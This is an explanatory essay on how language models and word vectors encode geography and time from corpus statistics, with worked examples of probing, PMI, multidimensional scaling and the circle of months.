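# Geography, time and other structure that language models learn from a whole corpus

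## What is fixed by a prompt, and what only by a whole corpus?

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it, called a corpus. A modern corpus can contain trillions of words from websites, books and articles. Models trained this way learn spelling and grammar, and also information about the things people write about. Researchers have used the internal numbers of such models to recover the rough positions of cities and the years in which historical figures died. The models had no map or calendar to learn from, so this information must have come from the text, but researchers disagree about how it got there and how much can be concluded from it.

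Part of the disagreement is about what a model can work out from its prompt, the text it is given. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. Anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the current position from a list of the moves so far (E3, D3, C5 and so on), because only one position fits the list. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) bases its treatment of the game on this fact. By contrast, no rule leads from the word "Paris" to the city's latitude, 48.9° north. A reader who has seen many Russian place names can guess roughly where Novosibirsk is, but the guess depends on those other names.

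An ordinary short story falls between a list of Othello moves and a bare name in how much the prompt fixes. Suppose Anna drops a key into her coat pocket, puts the coat on and walks out to the garden. The key is now in the garden, although no sentence states this. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the information state of a text as the set of all situations compatible with what the text has related so far. A statement such as "the key is in the garden" counts as true if it holds in every one of those situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. The story fixes this state much as the moves fix the board, but the reader needs more background knowledge. The rules of Othello fit on a page, while following Anna's key requires knowing what "pocket" means and something about coats, which the story doesn't explain.

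### Weights, activations and probes

To see where a model could store the latitude of Paris, we need to know roughly how models are trained. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the ones before it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", it might give the highest probability to "be". The training algorithm then computes a penalty, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually follows, and shifts the model's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce that penalty. It repeats this millions or billions of times.

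A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. Once training ends, they do not change, whatever a user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes, layer by layer, from its weights and a particular input to make a prediction, so they vary with the input. If the prompt is only "Paris" and the activations encode the city's latitude, that information must have come from the weights, which training on the corpus set.

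To work out an Othello position, a model needs a general procedure from its corpus and the particular moves from its prompt, whereas for the latitude of Paris the corpus has to supply the particulars as well. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and nobody gave it the rules or told it that a board existed. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% before training. The team then retrained it without any game that opened at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on games that included the missing quarter was still only 0.02%. So Othello-GPT had learned something that works like the rules, rather than only memorising transcripts, and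 it applied this to whatever moves the prompt contained.

Static word vectors are an older, simpler technique that makes corpus information easier to inspect. Each is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from co-occurrence (how often the word appears near each other word in the corpus). Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a well-known example from an early language model, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". "Paris" has one static vector for the French capital, the town in Texas and the Trojan prince. A modern model also starts with one generic vector per token, but it revises that vector at each layer based on the surrounding words, so its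 activations can differ between the city and the prince.

Neither a static vector nor a set of activations has a slot marked "latitude". Researchers look for such a quantity with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. Call these a₁ to a_d, where d ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 depending on the size of the model. The probe is then

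predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

and a fitting procedure chooses the w's that bring the predictions close to the true latitudes for one part of the places, with a penalty that keeps the w's from growing too large. The test is how well the same w's do on places that played no part in the fitting. The w's belong to the probe and have nothing to do with the model's own weights, which stay as they were.

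The usual score is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose a probe puts Paris at 45°, Cairo at 33° and Nairobi at 2° north. The true latitudes are 48.9°, 30.0° and −1.3°, so the squared errors add up to about 35. Guessing the mean of the three true latitudes for every city would give a total of about 1,286. R² is 1 − 35/1,286, or 0.97. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than the mean scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data. Gurnee and Tegmark's best linear probe for places across the world reached an R² of 0.91.

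*What do your logits know?* (2026) states the established view that a high probing score shows that information is available in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as it should.

### The octopus

Three years before Gurnee and Tegmark's map, Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as the strings of a language, and meaning as the relation between those strings and what speakers intend to communicate, which they said concerns things outside language.

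They illustrated the claim with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It understands no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts B off and answers in B's place. In one case, A builds a coconut catapult, sends the instructions and asks what B thinks of it. In another, a bear is chasing A, who has grabbed a couple of sticks and needs advice at once. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would have nothing useful to send back, because it has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

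Some of Bender and Koller's evidence soon became outdated. They had tried the bear emergency and some simple sums on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which did badly on both. The blogger Gwern Branwen then tried several of their prompts on its successor, GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts this episode but treats it as beside the point, because Bender and Koller meant the catapult and the bear as illustrations, not tests. Bender wrote in the conference chat that the thought experiment was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input.

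The octopus has plenty of messages but no contact with the islands. It could listen to everything sent over the cable for as long as it liked, and Bender and Koller still denied that it could learn what the words meant. Their argument was therefore always about a whole corpus. They never claimed that the problem was short prompts, so the latitude of Paris doesn't refute them just because no single prompt contains it. They also allow that the octopus might learn a great deal of statistical structure from the messages.

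### The input-function objection

A narrower complaint responds to what researchers found when they probed Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues could recover the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but only with a nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network. Their linear probes never got below 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that the model represents the squares relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported accuracies of up to 99%. Many readers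 took these results to show that a program that sees only move lists can build a model of the world behind them.

The objection to that reading runs as follows.

Premise 1: The input text, together with fixed rules, determines the world state (here, the board).

Premise 2: The model's activations are a function of the input text, and they preserve what is needed to work out that state.

If so, a suitable probe can recover the state from the activations whether or not the model has any grasp of a world.

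Conclusion: Recovering the state from the activations does not show that the model has any grasp of a world.

The argument has no agreed originator. In a comment on *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, an unnamed reader argues that any specific sequence of moves results in a specific state of the board, so it should be no surprise that the two are correlated. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell makes a similar argument against the nonlinear probes. If the activations were only a compressed copy of the move list, a powerful enough probe could unpack the moves and compute the board itself, so the result would reflect the probe's computation rather than the model's. A related objection appears in information theory. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) starts from an earlier result that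 a model's representations hold exactly the same information about a target as the original sentences do. Pimentel and Cotterell call this unintuitive and attribute it to the assumption that the observer already knows the true probabilities. Under their alternative measure, processing can help an observer with limited data.

Li and colleagues would grant the first premise, since they remark that it is straightforward to write a program that computes the board from the moves. The third premise is weaker, because it is true of an unlimited probe but doubtful for the probes that people actually use. Li's team also fitted its nonlinear probes to a copy of the network with random weights. That copy's activations are a function of the moves too, yet the error rate stayed above 25%, so the trained network was evidently doing a large part of the computation. Mitchell drew a similar lesson from the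 linear probes of Nanda and colleagues, which are too simple to reconstruct the game on their own. She withdrew that part of her criticism, though she still doubts that the model has anything like a person's abstract picture of the game.

The interventions are further evidence against the objection. Nanda and colleagues left the prompt unchanged but added to the activations the direction that their probe associated with "mine" for a chosen square, in effect flipping a disc in the model's representation of the board. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and counted an average of 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the direction would not change the predictions this way if it were merely correlated with the input.

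Part of the objection still stands. Othello-GPT shows that a model can learn, from examples alone, to compute a hidden state that its prompt determines, but it provides no evidence about states that the prompt leaves open. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking chess positions from lists of moves, warns against generalizing too far from chess, because chess is fully observed, deterministic and rule-governed and most of the world is not. The latitude of Paris is a better test because the prompt does not determine it, although a critic can still object that the model's map is merely a function of its training text.

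### Which facts count

Latitude and longitude are the standard examples of information that only a corpus can supply. Other examples are the date of a battle, the population of a town and the similarity between colours. A person who had only the prompt and a rulebook could not work out any of these. Nothing in the words "violet" and "turquoise" indicates how alike the two colours look, but work by Abdou and colleagues in 2021, cited by Williams, found a modest match between the activations for colour words and a standard set of coordinates for perceived colour.

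The boundary is not always sharp. One of Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets consists of New York Times headlines, and the task is to recover their publication dates. A reader who remembers the pandemic can place "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" in 2020, although the headline gives no date. The headline narrows down the answer, but the reader still needs background knowledge. A bare name such as "Cleopatra" narrows it down much less.

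Facts missing from a prompt are often stated in some other text. A biography of Dante Alighieri will normally give the year of his death. Gurnee and Tegmark took their world places from DBpedia, which is built from Wikipedia, and kept only those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. Articles on such places commonly give the coordinates near the top. A model could have learned these facts one at a time from sentences that state them, or pieced them together from the words that appear near a name across thousands of texts that never mention a latitude or a year. An accurate probe for latitude is compatible with either explanation. In the strict sense, corpus-level structure is a pattern that the corpus as a whole supports though no single text need state it, such as the positions of several thousand towns relative to one another.

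## How can word counts contain a map?

A corpus can contain the relative positions of towns even if no writer describes them, because people mention nearby places together more often than distant ones. A storm that floods Memphis, Tennessee, may well reach Nashville, about 300 km away, and one report then covers both. Bus routes, sports leagues and court districts also connect neighbouring towns, so writing about them puts the towns' names close together. *Grounding the Ungrounded* (Recchia and Louwerse, 2014) linked this pattern to the geographer Waldo Tobler's 1970 principle that nearby things are more related than distant ones.

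Simply counting how often two names appear together is a poor way to measure this, because writers mention big cities in all sorts of company. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for that. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x) is the number of times x occurs, divided by the number of words in the corpus. P(x, y) is the number of times x and y occur close together, say within five words, divided by the same total.

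Take an invented corpus of one million words, in which "Memphis" and "Nashville" occur 1,000 times each and "Chicago" 8,000 times. "Memphis" occurs near "Chicago" 16 times and near "Nashville" 8 times. P(Memphis) × P(Nashville) is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so chance alone would bring the two names together once. They actually occur together 8 times, so their PMI is log₂ 8, or 3. Chance would bring "Memphis" and "Chicago" together 8 times, so their PMI is log₂ (16/8), or 1. Memphis therefore has the higher PMI with Nashville, even though it occurs more often near Chicago. A PMI of zero means that two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. Recchia and Louwerse give the example of "horse", which occurs more often with "the" than with "saddle" but may still have the higher PMI with "saddle", because "the" is so common.

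### From distances to coordinates

PMI values measure how strongly pairs of names are associated. To turn them into coordinates, researchers treat a strong association as a short distance and a weak one as a long distance, then look for an arrangement of points that fits all the distances. The standard technique is classical multidimensional scaling, which is easiest to follow when the distances are exact.

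Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 high, with A at the bottom left, B at the bottom right, C at the top right and D at the top left. We know only the six distances: 4 for AB and CD, 3 for BC and AD, and 5 for the diagonals AC and BD. The procedure starts by squaring them.

| Squared distance | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 9 | 25 |
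| C | 25 | 9 | 0 | 16 |
| D | 9 | 25 | 16 | 0 |

The next step, double-centring, subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds the mean of the whole table, and multiplies the result by −½. Here every mean is 12.5. The diagonal entries become −½ × (0 − 12.5 − 12.5 + 12.5) = 6.25, and the entry for A and B becomes −½ × (16 − 12.5) = −1.75. *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?* (2021) gives the same step in matrix form as −VDV/2, where D is the table of squared distances and V is the matrix that does the centring.

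| Double-centred | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.25 | −1.75 | −6.25 | 1.75 |
| B | −1.75 | 6.25 | 1.75 | −6.25 |
| C | −6.25 | 1.75 | 6.25 | −1.75 |
| D | 1.75 | −6.25 | −1.75 | 6.25 |

This works because the squared distance between two cities is a·a + b·b − 2a·b, where a and b are their positions measured from the centre of the group. To compute a·b, we multiply the two horizontal coordinates, multiply the two vertical ones and add the results. Double-centring removes a·a and b·b, and the factor of −½ cancels the −2, which leaves a·b. Each entry in the second table is therefore a·b for a pair of cities, and we need to find coordinates that give these values.

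The points' coordinates come from the table's eigenvectors. To multiply the table by a list of four numbers, we multiply the entries in each row by the matching numbers in the list and add up the products for that row. With the list (−½, ½, ½, −½), row A gives −3.125 − 0.875 − 3.125 − 0.875 = −8, which is 16 times −½, the first number in the list. Each of the other rows also gives 16 times its matching number. A list that the table only rescales in this way is an eigenvector, and the factor, here 16, is its eigenvalue. The list (−½, −½, ½, ½) is another eigenvector, with eigenvalue 9. The other two eigenvalues are zero, so the points need only two dimensions.

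Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates, with horizontal positions from the first and vertical positions from the second. A is at (−2, −1.5), B at (2, −1.5), C at (2, 1.5) and D at (−2, 1.5). These are the corners of the 4 by 3 rectangle we started with.

Other answers fit the same distances. If we reverse the signs of the first eigenvector, it remains an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, but A and B swap sides and so do C and D, which gives the mirror image. All six distances are unchanged, because a horizontal gap of −4 has the same square as a gap of 4. We can also turn the rectangle through any angle θ, which moves a point from (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the squared distance between any two points stays the same. After a quarter turn, A is at (1.5, −2) and C at (−1.5, 2). They are 3 apart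 in one direction and 4 in the other, so the diagonal is still 5. No rotation turns the rectangle into its mirror image, because the route A, B, C, D runs anticlockwise round one and clockwise round the other.

Exact distances are rare in practice, but the method tolerates errors. *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (2019) describes a map of ten American cities recovered from road distances, which are longer than straight lines. When the distances fit no flat map exactly, the procedure keeps only the two largest eigenvalues. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) starts with train times between Swiss cities and produces a usable map, although the map had to be rotated and rescaled to match the real one.

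### Fifty American cities

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tried to derive a map from newspaper text. They chose the 50 largest cities in the United States, though they mistakenly included Colorado Springs and left out Pittsburgh. They took samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* of the mid-1990s. They hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together."

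In samples of this size, "Memphis" and "Nashville" might never appear in the same paragraph, so Louwerse and Zwaan used latent semantic analysis (LSA), an early way of computing static word vectors. LSA starts from a table with a row for every word and a column for every paragraph (53,263 by 35,299 for the *New York Times*), reweights the counts so that the most common words don't dominate, and compresses each row to 300 numbers. This compression can give two names similar vectors even if they never share a paragraph. Louwerse and Zwaan measured the similarity of two cities by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. They then turned the 50 by 50 table of cosines into distances and applied a version of multidimensional scaling that adjusts the points step by step.

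They scored the maps by bidimensional regression, which lays one map over another as closely as it can and measures how well the points match. The score is a correlation, r, whose square is comparable to R². For the *Wall Street Journal* r was 0.53, for the *Los Angeles Times* 0.43 and for the *New York Times* 0.28. The squares are 0.28, 0.18 and 0.08, so even the best map accounted for little more than a quarter of the variation in the cities' positions.

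The vectors contained a lot of information unrelated to geography. "New York" had a cosine of 0.88 with "New Orleans" and 0.54 with "a new book", because all three contain the word "new". "Washington" could mean the state or the capital. Louwerse and Zwaan concluded that any correlation was remarkable under these conditions, which is reasonable because the newspapers weren't written to teach geography.

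They also considered a simpler explanation. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look alike only because "Tennessee" follows both. To check, they used word counts from a trillion words of web text to find how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other, as in "flights from Dallas to Houston". The map from these raw counts reached an r of 0.32. So the result didn't depend on newspapers or on LSA, but the map was no better even though the web collection was about 250,000 times the size of the newspaper samples.

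The maps also varied with where the paper was published. Maps from the *Los Angeles Times* had larger errors for western cities than maps from the two New York papers, which had larger errors in the Midwest and Northeast. A similar bias affected counts of single names. How often a paper named a city correlated well with the city's population (r between 0.61 and 0.85), but the *Los Angeles Times* sample mentioned Washington 2,404 times and Los Angeles only 948 times.

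Twenty-eight students at the University of Memphis marked the same cities on a sheet that was blank except for two axes. The paper's abstract describes the computed estimates as akin to the human ones, but how close they are depends on the measure. On bidimensional regression the students scored 0.56, which was not significantly better than the newspaper estimates. On each coordinate separately, the students' average positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude, while the newspaper estimates correlated at between 0.29 and 0.61. The newspaper maps also predicted between 16% and 35% of the variation in where the students put the cities, and Louwerse and Zwaan suggested that people may pick up some geography from reading. That may be true, but the placements of students who have seen a map of the United States will match the newspaper maps to some extent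 anyway, because both reflect where the cities actually are.

### China, the Middle East and Middle-earth

The method also works in other languages. *The Chinese Route Argument* (Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai, 2012) applied it to a collection of Chinese books, from classic novels to military history, and to a collection of Arabic books and news. The Chinese map of 48 cities had an r of 0.57, and the Middle Eastern map of 50 cities had an r of 0.53. Shuffled data gave an average of about 0.13, which is also a useful baseline for the earlier 0.28.

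In the American study, the first dimension from the scaling corresponded to longitude and the second to latitude, while in the Chinese study the order was reversed. Nothing in the text determines which axis is which, so the researchers identified them by comparing the points with a real map.

The coordinates that Louwerse and colleagues list for Middle Eastern cities resemble a map less than the correlation suggests. Ardabil and Kerman, about 1,200 km apart at opposite ends of Iran, have almost the same coordinates, and so do Mosul and Najaf, roughly 500 km apart in Iraq. The map correctly puts nearly all the Iranian cities on one side and all the Iraqi ones on the other, so much of the correlation may come from sorting cities by country.

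In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) found that how often cities are mentioned together in Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicts their longitude and latitude in Middle-earth, a place no reader could have visited. It probably helps that Tolkien's characters mostly travel on foot or on horseback from one place to the next, so the order of the story follows the layout of the land.

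A fictional world also made it easier to separate reading from looking at maps. In the Middle-earth study (Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse, 2013, *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics*), one group had read the books, while the other had studied a map and never seen the text. Both groups drew the cities from memory. The map group came closer to the true layout, but the readers' drawings agreed better with the positions computed from word counts. This is better evidence than the Memphis students could provide that people learn geography from text, though readers may have worked out the layout from Tolkien's descriptions of journeys without tracking which names occur together.

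### How good can the maps get?

Recchia and Louwerse accepted that the 2009 maps gave a fairly unreliable picture of the United States. They reran the study with different settings, such as excluding short documents, varying the size of the corpus and changing the number of dimensions in the vectors. The best settings gave an r above 0.6 for all three newspapers. Changing the minimum document length alone moved the average r between 0.24 and 0.66. They identified the best settings by comparing the results with the true map, so 0.66 is probably somewhat inflated, and a person with only the text couldn't have known which version to trust.

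Supplying some true positions helped more. Recchia and Louwerse first fixed 49 of the 50 cities at their real coordinates and used the text only to place the remaining one. This raised the best score only slightly, to 0.68, but made the result much less sensitive to the settings.

They then used the trillion-word web collection to compute the PMI between each of the 50 cities and each of 1,283 American places with known coordinates. They left out names that are also English words, which would rule out Mobile, Alabama. To estimate a city's position, they took the known places with the highest PMI to it, discarded any more than 600 miles from the centre of that group, and averaged the latitudes and longitudes of the rest. The correlation with the true positions was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many high-PMI places they used, and the average error was smallest with ten.

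This version used both far more text and more known positions than the newspaper studies, so it doesn't show which helped more. Recchia and Louwerse offered it only as proof that the method can work. The known positions fix the map's orientation and scale, as they do with Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe.

The approach doesn't require a text that anyone can read. The Indus Valley Civilisation left short inscriptions in a script that nobody has deciphered. Recchia and Louwerse's *Archaeology Through Computational Linguistics* (2015) uses statistics of these inscriptions to predict the relative locations of the sites where archaeologists found them. It also proposes the most probable origins of four sealings (lumps of clay stamped with a seal) whose excavation sites are unknown. The proposed explanation is that the statistics reflect historical contact between the sites.

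### Do the names have to occur together?

All of these studies used text that people wrote for their own purposes, so it was hard to tell which feature of the text produced the maps. Writers might mention neighbouring cities together more often, or the surrounding words might indicate where the cities are. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, separated these two explanations by creating their own corpora. They drew maps of 20 cities, placed at random, in two clusters or in a circle, and generated a statement for each ordered pair, such as "A north_of B" or "A near_to B". Each corpus contained 10,000 statements. In some corpora every statement was equally common, while in others statements about nearby cities were more common.

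Avery and colleagues trained four standard models on each corpus, including LSA and a version of PMI, and rebuilt the maps by multidimensional scaling. When pairs of nearby cities appeared more often, the correlations with the original map were mostly between 0.67 and 1.00. When every pair was equally common, most correlations fell below 0.5 and were not significant, even though the statements still described the whole layout. The exceptions were two models that reached 0.77 on the clustered map, but the two clusters still overlapped in the plotted example. The standard models evidently relied on how often names occurred together and made little use of the content of the statements.

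A different kind of model did much better. It stores each statement separately and calculates how similar two cities are only when queried, by comparing how each relates to other cities. If A and B are both far from C, the model treats them as more similar, and if A is near C but B is far from it, the model treats them as less similar. Its correlations were between 0.83 and 1.00 on the corpora in which every pair was equally common.

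So a text can describe a map in its statements as well as in the frequency of its names, and the standard count-based methods mostly miss the statements. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether names have to occur together in ordinary text, because its artificial corpora contained only city names and words for direction or distance. In a newspaper, two cities that never share a sentence might still resemble each other because both occur with "Mississippi", "barge" and "catfish", and LSA was designed to exploit such overlap.

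### Which way is north?

Distances between cities can't distinguish a map from its mirror image, but a corpus also contains the words for compass directions. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (Gatti, Marelli and colleagues, 2022) used these words with existing static word vectors for 25 European capitals in eight languages. It defined a city's linguistic latitude as the cosine between its vector and the vector for "North", minus the cosine between its vector and the vector for "South". Linguistic longitude used "East" and "West" in the same way. Oslo should then score high on latitude and Athens low, and no real map is needed to orient the points.

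Both measures correlated with the true coordinates, but weakly. Real latitude accounted for 24% of the variation in linguistic latitude, and real longitude for 10% of the variation in linguistic longitude. Part of the signal may come from climate or politics, if writers associate northern cities with snow or divide Europe into East and West. Still, the text contained some information about direction, which multidimensional scaling had lost because it used only the distances between cities.

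Gatti and colleagues also asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities was further north. Real latitude better predicted whether the students were right, and linguistic latitude better predicted how quickly they answered.

The other way to fix the orientation is to learn the positions of a few cities from outside the text. Louwerse and colleagues argued that a reader who knows where Ürümqi is, and that the other words are names of Chinese cities, could work out where the rest are. For multidimensional scaling, one city isn't enough, because the map can still turn around that point, grow or shrink, and flip over. A second known city fixes the angle and the scale, but the map can still be a mirror image. If we know where A and B are in the rectangle, C and D could still lie above or below the line between them. A third known city, off the line between the first two, rules out the mirror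 image. An outline of China might replace the extra cities if the points fitted inside it only one way.

The map has no scale because word counts don't measure distance in kilometres. A higher PMI suggests a shorter distance, but how much shorter depends on a conversion rule that the researcher chooses. Avery and colleagues used a form of scaling that keeps only the order of the distances, from nearest to farthest.

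Each point is labelled with a name from the text, but even a perfect layout wouldn't show that the point labelled "Memphis" stands for the city on the Mississippi. This is part of the problem of reference. The numbers in the rectangle example fit the corners of a 4 by 3 carpet as well as they fit four cities.

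## Why do word vectors arrange months in a circle and years in a line?

To get a map from word counts, Louwerse and Zwaan had to turn associations into distances and then search for a layout that fitted them. Static word vectors can produce similar layouts without those steps. In vectors computed from English Wikipedia, the names of the months form a circle in calendar order, and the years from 1700 to 2020 lie in order along an open curve. These shapes appear when we plot the vectors along their first few principal components, the directions in which they vary most.

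*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle and the line from word counts. January and February occur together about as often as June and July do, because both pairs are a month apart. If how often two months occur together depends only on the gap between them, the circle follows mathematically.

### From a table of counts to vectors

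The theory starts with a table that has a row and a column for each of the 25,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia. The entry for words i and j is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)] ÷ ½[P(i, j) + P(i) × P(j)]

M is close to PMI if we use natural logarithms, as the rest of this section does. For "Memphis" and "Chicago" in the invented corpus above, PMI is 0.69 and M is 0.67. For "Memphis" and "Nashville", PMI is 2.08 but M is 1.56. M cannot exceed 2, so it is easier to approximate than PMI.

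Word2vec, a popular program from 2013, goes through a text and adjusts the word vectors so that words that occur together get more similar vectors. Karkada and others showed in 2025 that the result is close to what we get by taking the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues and multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Multidimensional scaling ends with the same step. To find the shape that the months make, we need the eigenvectors of their 12 by 12 block of the table.

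### A season behind the words

Karkada and colleagues propose a simple model of why the months' block is so regular. Many words have a season. "Ski" is more common in writing about winter and "beach" in writing about summer. The time of year, t, is then a latent variable, an unstated quantity that shapes which words occur together. Each word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

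P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. Suppose that g is 0.8 times a cosine that completes one cycle a year, and that "ski" peaks in January. "Ski" is then 1.8 times as common as usual in January, 0.2 times as common in July, and exactly as common as usual in April and October.

Suppose also that two words have nothing in common except their seasons, so that at any given time of year they occur independently. Their probability of occurring together at time t is then the product P(i | t) × P(j | t). To get the probability for the whole corpus, we average this over the year. The terms with a single g average to zero, which leaves

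P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × [1 + the average of g(t − tᵢ) × g(t − tⱼ)]

The product of two cosines, cos a × cos b, equals ½cos(a − b) + ½cos(a + b). In our case a − b depends only on how far apart the two peaks are, while the cosine of a + b runs through two full cycles over the year and averages to zero. The average is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 × ½, or 0.32, times the cosine of the separation. For two words whose peaks are d months apart,

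PMI = ln(1 + 0.32 × cos(30° × d))

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.39 |

The formula now depends only on the gap between the peak times. If we moved every word's peak forward by two months, the table would stay the same. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry.

### Why the eigenvectors are waves

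K(d) is the PMI of two month names d months apart. Each row of the months' block contains the same numbers as the row above, shifted by one place. On a calendar drawn as a circle, each month has an angle x, starting at 0° for January and increasing by 30° per month. The cosines of these angles form a wave, with 1 for January, 0.87 for February, 0.5 for March and so on down to −1 for July and back up.

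To multiply a row by this list, we can pair the month d places before x with the month d places after it. Both have the same PMI, K(d), and cos(x + d) + cos(x − d) equals 2 × cos x × cos d. So cos x factors out of the whole sum:

cos x × [K(0) + 2K(1)cos 30° + 2K(2)cos 60° + … + 2K(5)cos 150° + K(6)cos 180°]

The bracket is the same for every month, so the table only rescales the wave. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the bracket, which is 1.97 with the numbers above. We used only the fact that the values of K depend on the gap, not the values themselves. By the same reasoning, the sine wave, which peaks three months later, is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Each month therefore gets two coordinates of equal weight, proportional to cos x and sin x, which place the months on a circle with neighbours 30° apart.

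Waves with two, three or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors. The number of cycles has to be whole because December leads back to January. In the worked example, the wave with two cycles has an eigenvalue of only −0.16, so the circle accounts for nearly all the structure. In the real Wikipedia counts, association falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows, and faster waves matter more than in the worked example. If association fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) every six months, the eigenvalue for two cycles would be about 27% of that for one cycle, and the eigenvalue for three cycles about 12%. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle.

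A third dimension adds a wave with two cycles, which might lift January and July and lower April and October. This bends the circle into the saddle shape of a Pringles crisp. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) had already found, in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, that the loop of months in the activations of the language model Mistral 7B curves through a third dimension, which isn't visible in the usual view from above.

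Real counts follow the symmetry fairly well, though not exactly. Storan, Tolias and Miolane tested it in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, with 17 million words. They replaced the entry for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart, and these averages predicted the original entries with an R² of 0.87. Neighbouring months on the resulting circle were typically 31° apart, close to the 30° of even spacing. Karkada and colleagues' model also fit well, except for how often a month occurs near itself. This error adds roughly the same amount to every entry on the table's diagonal, so it shifts all the eigenvalues almost equally and barely changes the eigenvectors.

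### Years and states

Years don't form a cycle, so a year at either end of the list has neighbours on one side only, and we can no longer pair each year d places before with one d places after. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for association that falls exponentially with the gap between years. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave rises from a trough near the earliest years to a peak near the latest. The next one peaks in the middle of the period and falls towards both ends. If we plot one against the other, the years form an arch, with the early eighteenth century at one end and the early twenty-first at the other.

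The years in the Wikipedia vectors follow these curves closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that 1914 and 1939 do not follow the same pattern as other years.

The curve also appears in the activations of large models. Modell and colleagues isolated the part of GPT-2's activations that encodes the year, then ranked the years of the twentieth century by their position along the curve. The rank correlation with the true order was above 0.99. They suggest that the bending may be useful. A weighted sum of the coordinates can recover the year from a straight line, but from a curve that bends through several dimensions it can also recover more complicated functions of the year. This may be true of a large model, but usefulness isn't needed to explain the bending, because years also form a curve in static word vectors, which are trained only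 to reproduce word counts.

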